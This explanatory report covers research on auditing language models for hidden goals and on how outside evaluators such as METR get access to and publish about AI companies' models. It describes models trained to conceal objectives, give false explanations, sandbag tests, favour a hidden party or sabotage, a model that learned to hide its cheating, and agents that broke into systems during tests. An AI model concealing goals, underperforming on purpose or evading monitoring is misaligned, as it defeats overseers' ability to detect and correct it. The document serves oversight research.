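Four teams is also a very small sample. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the API. That team may have had less skill or luck.

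Marks and colleagues got some information about this model with black-box methods. The model mentioned the reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples when they had it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a description of an assistant's odd behaviour. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples with the first technique, or 25 with the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention.

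In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a close copy of the model by following the same three stages with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. After the concealment training, both techniques revealed the objective in almost no samples. A sparse autoencoder did find a feature that became active when the model exploited the supposed flaws. The researchers did not run a blind game, so they could not tell whether the feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

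### Comparing tools on many models

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can play it repeatedly. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent given the human teams' challenge won 42% of the time. Researchers have since used AI auditors to compare tools on many models with different secrets.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret.

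Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model, so its success rate with chat alone was the baseline.

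Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might use ten facts about a car to decide whether to buy it, though only one to four of those facts mattered. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some received no training in explanation. An auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

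| Experiment | Basic queries only | Best black-box tool | White-box tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues: coded instruction and user's gender | Lowest | Over 90% | Between the two |
| AuditBench: hidden behaviour identified | 35.5% | 58.0% | About 35% (average of five) |
| Pando: decisions predicted, truthful explanations | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% (best) |
| Pando: decisions predicted, no explanation training | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% (best) |
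| Pando: decisions predicted, false explanations | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% (best) |

Percentages from different experiments are not comparable, because guessing would get about half of the Pando decisions right and almost none of the AuditBench behaviours. The Pando black-box figures come from an auditor that also read the model's explanations. False explanations made the auditor's predictions slightly worse.

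Black-box tools did better than white-box tools on AuditBench and on two of the three secrets. On the third, the secret word, all methods mostly failed when the auditor asked about the word directly. In the Pando experiments, the best white-box tool had an advantage only when the model's own explanations were missing or false. Auditors most need help in those cases, but the gain over basic queries was only about four or five percentage points.

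The internal tool helped more when queries were scarce. When only three example decisions were available instead of ten, it raised accuracy by about ten points for models whose explanations were missing or false. An auditor with a tight limit on API requests may therefore benefit more from internal access than one with no limit.

The best tool can vary between AuditBench behaviours. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when asked about particular laws. In one version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the total to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. Two black-box tools reached 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but with one black-box tool it did so in 14 or 15 of 16 runs in two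 versions of the model.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, where they looked for differences in behaviour between two models. Having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as using a sparse autoencoder.

"Black-box" access in these studies includes requests that most chatbot users cannot make. The most successful tools let the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, or have the model continue a text that isn't divided into user and assistant turns. These tools don't require the weights, but the provider must allow such requests. A company could give outside auditors much of the benefit by lifting restrictions on the format of queries.

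### Why internal tools can fail to help

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much an internal tool can add. Let D be the decisions the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's decision in a new case X. If A is the best accuracy an auditor could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much W reveals about the new decision beyond what the auditor already knows. If the model has already truthfully explained the rule, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. Researchers who never ask the model to explain itself may therefore credit an internal tool with a discovery that a simple question would have produced.

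Some tools also detect that a model represents a fact without showing whether the fact affects its decision. In the Pando study, the logit lens, which converts activations in a middle layer into the words they would predict, mostly reflected which fact was being examined. It could show that the model represented a car's colour, but not whether the colour mattered. The best white-box method estimated how much each fact contributed to a decision, and its scores depended mainly on whether the fact was part of the hidden rule.

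Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations during the refusal may contain little trace of the secret. Their white-box tools helped more when the model was doing a task that required the secret.

The formula's lower limit of zero applies only to an auditor who uses the information perfectly. The AuditBench agent often did worse with an extra tool. With one tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, the agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent spent its time on these. In other runs, a sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model whose hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

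The agent also underused good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, the agent never tried it, and with the basic black-box tools it did no better than with chat alone. The 58% success rate came from a setup where a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that automated questioning beat the internal tools available in early 2026, but weaker evidence that questioning reveals more than the weights could. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might make better use of both kinds of tool.

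How the researchers trained the models mattered as much as the tools. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker concealment training. On models trained on the same kind of documents but with stronger concealment training, internal tools lowered the rate by more than three points. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. On these, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points over chat alone.

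### Finding hidden abilities

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it could. This could lead an evaluator to judge a dangerous model safe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

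The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and read their activations, but could not retrain them. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagging model, and wrongly suspected all three harmless ones. They put the chance of sandbagging at 95% for one harmless model, which was a copy of the weak model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

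Internal access had given the auditors the right answer about the model they missed. Probes trained to detect deception gave it high scores on many tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless double negatives in other models, and the auditors did not trust them enough to overrule their conclusions from the models' answers. The auditors had expected strong models, so ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to them.

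In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. They gave a model one correct worked example of a task and checked whether its score on that task jumped. The sandbagging model they had missed improved so much that they raised their estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one harmless model. But they lost confidence in their one correct answer from the first phase, because they ran out of time to retrain that model on the task where it was sandbagging. Retraining it after the game raised its score on that task by about 35 points.

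In the end, the auditors classified two of the five models correctly. This is weak evidence about the value of retraining, because they also had more time in total and the game involved only one team. The poor result in the first phase could also partly be bad luck, since someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time.

Retraining on a single example was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it also raised one harmless model's score on a difficult science test by 10 points. Retraining was therefore better at showing what a model could do than whether it had been hiding that ability.

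Light retraining may also expose hidden behaviours other than sandbagging. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that adjusting a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The researchers tested this in controlled settings and have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

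Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide what it is doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. The result supports Anthropic's narrow conclusion that its audits would catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company.

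### Are planted behaviours realistic?

Researchers plant behaviours in models so that they know what an investigation should find, but planting can make a behaviour unusually easy to detect by examining the model's internals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 such models with those of the original models. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and should leave much fainter traces. The method also requires a copy of the model from before the extra training, which outsiders often lack.

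This problem changed the results on secret knowledge. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box tools looked unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. After they added such conversations, these tools were largely ineffective when the auditor asked for the word directly.

Training can also make a planted behaviour too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models in *How to train your model organism* and found that the original training had damaged their ability to hold a conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. They planted the same rules again with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the models may partly explain its poor results in the original study, although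 the evidence is only correlational.

The same team planted biases in 163 medical models and found that the value of internal tools depended on the bias. All three tools they tried helped an AI auditor discover that a model treated patients differently by race. When the bias concerned age, one of the tools lowered the auditor's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

Natural behaviours could be easier or harder to detect than planted ones. A model that worked out for itself how to hide an ability might reveal this in its written reasoning, whereas the UK models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it. But a natural behaviour might disappear whenever the model recognised an audit.

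The auditors in these games also had good reason to expect a problem. Every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't account for false alarms about normal models. When hidden behaviours are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct reports. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 have a hidden behaviour, and an auditor finds 58% of them but also reports one in 10% of the normal models. The auditor will make about 12 correct reports and 98 false ones, so only about 11% of the reports will be right. False alarms were a problem in the UK game, which included harmless models.

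Auditors of real models may also have less idea of what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to favour a particular party in certain situations. Black-box audits failed to detect this unless the auditor already knew whom the model favoured. Even when an automated auditor knew both the party and the situation, the behaviour appeared in only 40% to 70% of its conversations with the trained models. The smallest model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations before this training, so an auditor who couldn't compare the trained model with the original could easily have mistaken ordinary behaviour for loyalty.

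## Evaluators inside the company and what they may publish

Testing an AI system cannot reveal some important facts about it. In August 2026 Anthropic's risk report disclosed that the company had a model, called Model 2, that it did not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also disclosed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover contractors' chats for the eleven months ending in April 2026. A tester with an ordinary API account could not have discovered either fact. An evaluator embedded in the company can look for such facts in its records and question the people involved.

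Apollo Research has argued for assessing training runs as well as finished models. This could help evaluators detect cases like the one in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where a model learned during training to hide its cheating. Someone who received only the finished model would have read innocent-looking reasoning, but someone who had followed the training could have seen that the model stopped mentioning its cheating while continuing to cheat.

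Evaluators also want to know how a company uses a model before releasing it. In a January 2025 post in its *Updates*, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) argued that models can be dangerous before public release, so testing them just beforehand does not adequately manage the risk. A company's staff may already have used the model for months by then.

METR later examined the companies' own procedures. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed previously unknown vulnerabilities.

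### The four-company pilot

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would stop them). Queries to a model can provide evidence about means and, less reliably, about motive. Opportunity depends on security and monitoring that only the company can describe. METR concluded that the agents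 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. This gave METR more independence than some earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

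METR acknowledged that a company could withdraw from the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and that METR would not have told the public. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether any others started and left. Private tests on Chatbot Arena in early 2025 were similarly hidden from the public.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with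 them.

METR stood by its conclusions, and there is no sign that the omissions reversed any of them. But nearly all these choices worked in the companies' favour, so the absence of a criticism from the report is weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise. The report is also of little use to a customer or regulator who wants to know which of the four companies has the best safeguards.

METR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 was much more limited than the pilot. METR had ten business days of API access, relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, and produced a text that Anthropic could edit. Readers have better reason to believe that the words and judgements in the pilot report are METR's own.

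### Reviewing a company's case

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports that argue for its view of how dangerous its models are. An evaluator who sees more of the underlying evidence than the public does can check whether the evidence supports that view.

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a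 major field since its release.

A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed most of what the review found. The February report relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal research tests, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. By contrast, METR had examined each of five redactions and the labels describing them in a March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

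Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production software. The report said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

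METR also received a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

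The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.3 or 1.97, or know that Anthropic thought the factor might already have passed 2. Anthropic could have published its estimate and uncertainty without revealing any research technique.

The number mattered because Anthropic had made it part of its safety rules. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects two things:

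- Overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with the August report that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after the period the report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made more progress in that time than it would previously have made in seven months.

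### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a second report the same day, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had invited METR to do the assessment, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The report came out while Anthropic was preparing to go public. It isn't obvious which result would have suited the company, since fast progress might have attracted investors, but crossing a safety threshold could have worried them.

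Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR staff access close to that of its employees. METR appears not to have used Anthropic's unreleased models for the assessment, though headlines such as Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) could suggest that it had. METR's own description, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists metrics on training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, forecasts for a future model,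 and interviews, but does not mention running the models. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says only that METR lacked "unrestricted" access, which is compatible with Brinsa's account. METR had used companies' internal models in the spring pilot, which may have added to the confusion.

METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for the unreleased models. If Anthropic had become better at bringing out its models' abilities over the period, the scores could have risen faster than the models improved. An evaluator with access to the old and new models could check this by running them with the same test setup.

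METR's access was still valuable. Brinsa reports that the access went beyond what METR had expected, although Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR learned, for instance, when each unreleased model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place those models on the same timeline as the released ones.

### How METR reached "about twice as fast"

The main public measurement uses the Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the original index to combine the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose in two periods:

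speed-up = (yearly rise since October 2025) / (yearly rise from March 2024 to October 2025)

It got 1.9, which means that a year of recent progress was worth almost two years at the earlier rate.

The unreleased models affected both the size of this estimate and its interpretation. A model that is much better than expected could be a single jump, after which progress continues at its old speed, or the start of a faster trend. Only later models can show which. Mowshowitz argues that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the data from Anthropic's public models alone, but not the data that includes its internal models. He adds that the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

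The estimate remains uncertain, as the different analyses show:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

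The confidence interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of question difficulty. Changing that assumed distribution can put the result anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. Its models also now score so high on many benchmarks that the tests can measure little further improvement.

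All these figures concern well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can grade. They provide much less evidence about open-ended work, such as deciding which research question to pursue.

METR's judgement was not unanimous either. Most of the team, but not all, thought that progress had roughly doubled.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this guess very uncertain. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

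Employees gave more dramatic estimates in informal Slack polls, saying on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still have to wait for computing time, and the experiment may fail.

Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the project nor saw the full text, used a simple model to show that the two figures could both be right. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each supplied half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double. Research also needs compute for experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress requires nine times (3²) as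 much effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, and raises it to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones.

This calculation is very sensitive to the published estimate. Under the same assumptions, and before any adjustment for harder ideas, an overall speed-up of 1.3 would require about 2.6 times as much labour, while a speed-up of 3 would require 25 times as much. The agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the employees' figure of twelve therefore proves little.

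Cotra also concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's stock market filing had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Cotra is right, because METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in METR's comparison period, a doubling from that rate might not meet the policy's definition.

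### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The report opens by stating that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

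A table in the report lists which evidence METR could discuss and which it could not. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions made some conclusions harder to check than others. Readers can see the AECI evidence for the claim that progress has doubled, and they can debate how METR analysed it. They can see much less of the support for the claim that AI is the main cause because, as Cotra notes, METR's reasons are redacted. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Governments might care about that finding more than any other, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis.

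METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would probably not have settled how fast Anthropic was progressing. METR saw all of it and still would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, a range about as wide as the one from the public AECI analyses. Other experts could still have used the full text to test METR's interpretation and perhaps reach a different one, whereas now they can only decide how far to trust METR.

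Anthropic told METR that it had cut confidential details because they might help rival companies speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but gave the same reason for them and added that the missing details had commercial value.

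This is a reasonable concern, especially for a company that wants the industry to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in September, during METR's assessment. A description of a successful training method could help a rival copy it. The argument is less obviously convincing for a forecast or an overall estimate of algorithmic progress, from which rivals would learn what Anthropic had achieved but not how, though these figures might help them decide where to invest. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary.

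Because the redactions were disclosed, readers at least know that METR saw more than the public evidence. METR's report also revealed that the project was supposed to include a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Under the terms of the spring pilot, a company could have withdrawn altogether without readers hearing about it.

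### Comparing the agreements

Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, covered six METR staff and compared them to examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic said it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions, and that other evaluators would get less access and more limited rights to publish. The exact wording of such terms matters. In the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement, Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its conclusions but could redact any non-public information, which included most of the important evidence.

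In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessor to delay publication.

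| Arrangement | What the evaluator could use | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, spring 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information | Its private information, and whether to withdraw without notice |
| Review of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly information from Anthropic, with ten business days of API access | Edits to the text |
| Anthropic acceleration assessment, August to October 2026 | Internal data and interviews | Individual requests for access, and redaction of any non-public information |
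| OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced November 2026 | Access within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Working with four assessors gives OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic's closer relationship with METR, since different groups may notice different problems. This helps only if their scopes overlap, because outsiders can't compare findings on the same question if each assessor examines a different part of the company. The right to request delays could also matter a great deal at a company whose models change every few weeks, because a warning about an internal model loses much of its value once the company has replaced that model.

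Access also has to last long enough for evaluators to see whether a company fixes what they find. After METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting systems in use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the fixes.

### Can an evaluator that needs access stay independent?

METR is funded by donations and does not depend on AI companies for its income. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

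METR depends on the companies for access, and it warned readers that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. One member of the team also had a personal conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

METR's record suggests this dependence has not stopped it from disagreeing publicly with Anthropic. It called the evidence in the February risk report inadequate, found that the August models might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not, and told readers how much Anthropic had removed from the November report. But METR chose to publish these disagreements, and the spring report acknowledges that it left out other criticisms. Readers cannot know how many there were or how serious they were.

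An evaluator also has to take some of a company's statements on trust. After reviewing a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, METR said it had assumed the company was answering many questions in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. The later projects gave METR more data to compare with what staff said, but still no way to prove that Anthropic had handed over every relevant record.

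### The request for the full text

Britain's House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic for a full copy of the November assessment, which METR had seen. Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers' work if it became public.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepted that there was a case for not publishing such information, but argued that Anthropic could still share it confidentially with a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. In the United States, Mowshowitz has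 backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Byrne's request is hard to refuse on Anthropic's stated grounds, because a confidential copy would help rivals only if someone leaked it. Members of Parliament would probably need expert help to interpret the technical evidence, and the public still could not check it. But unlike METR, the committee can continue its work without Anthropic's goodwill.

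## Laws, security costs and ways to check claims without full access

Anthropic declined to give a House of Commons committee the full text of METR's report. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. A company that refuses the Commission's formal demand for access to a model could face a fine. California and New York rely on written reports instead, and neither state's law gives officials a right to test a model.

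| Law or code | Who gets access | To what | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model, potentially including weights and source code | When the Commission requests it | No duty to publish the findings |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Outside evaluators, usually chosen by the company | "Appropriate" access and information | Before and after release | A summary, where needed to manage risk |
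| California, SB 53 | The state's emergency services office | Incident reports and risk summaries | Since 1 January 2026 | The company's safety framework and model reports, with redactions |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incident reports and other filings | From 1 January 2027 | The company's safety framework and model reports, with redactions |

### Europe's power to test models

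Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model. The office can do this to check whether a company is obeying the Act, if the information the office has already requested is not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

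The Act mentions only APIs and other "appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies that the Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the computers that host the model, and for everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also set a minimum speed, so a company can't comply by offering an API too slow for the tests. It can require the company to switch off any logging of the Commission's activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn what the tests are and prepare for them.

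The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. It must take into account any contracts they have had with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with such companies. Applying the rule strictly could therefore exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, but applying it leniently could let a company's regular evaluator test that company on the Commission's behalf.

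The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change this power. The European Commission's *Article 92* shows the text as of 27 July, with no changes marked. While the EU was still negotiating the omnibus, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the proposal's main delay concerned high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, not the supervision of general-purpose models.

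The Commission's power to examine models before release is less clear. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over this exemption after two incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews reported that the AI Office found the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and then sent them requests for information. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the strongest access power in any of these laws may not apply to the companies' strongest models, which are unreleased.

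So far, the Commission has announced only requests for information, which come before an evaluation. It sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The AI Office may also lack the staff to do many evaluations. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

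The public may learn little from an evaluation, because neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish its findings. But if the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company describe each piece of information the company has redacted. It can also disclose information over the company's objection if the public interest is strong enough. METR had no comparable power over Anthropic's redactions.

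### The Code of Practice and the state laws

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time, but the Code only partly defines that word. Each company sends the AI Office a report on its model, and publishes a summary only if that is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

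California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training, to publish a report when they release one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and their model reports must summarise their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any. Companies can redact trade secrets and security information, but they must keep the full version for five years and must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why. This prevents the unmarked omissions that METR's four-company pilot allowed.

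SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't request these documents, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymized annual summary of incidents.

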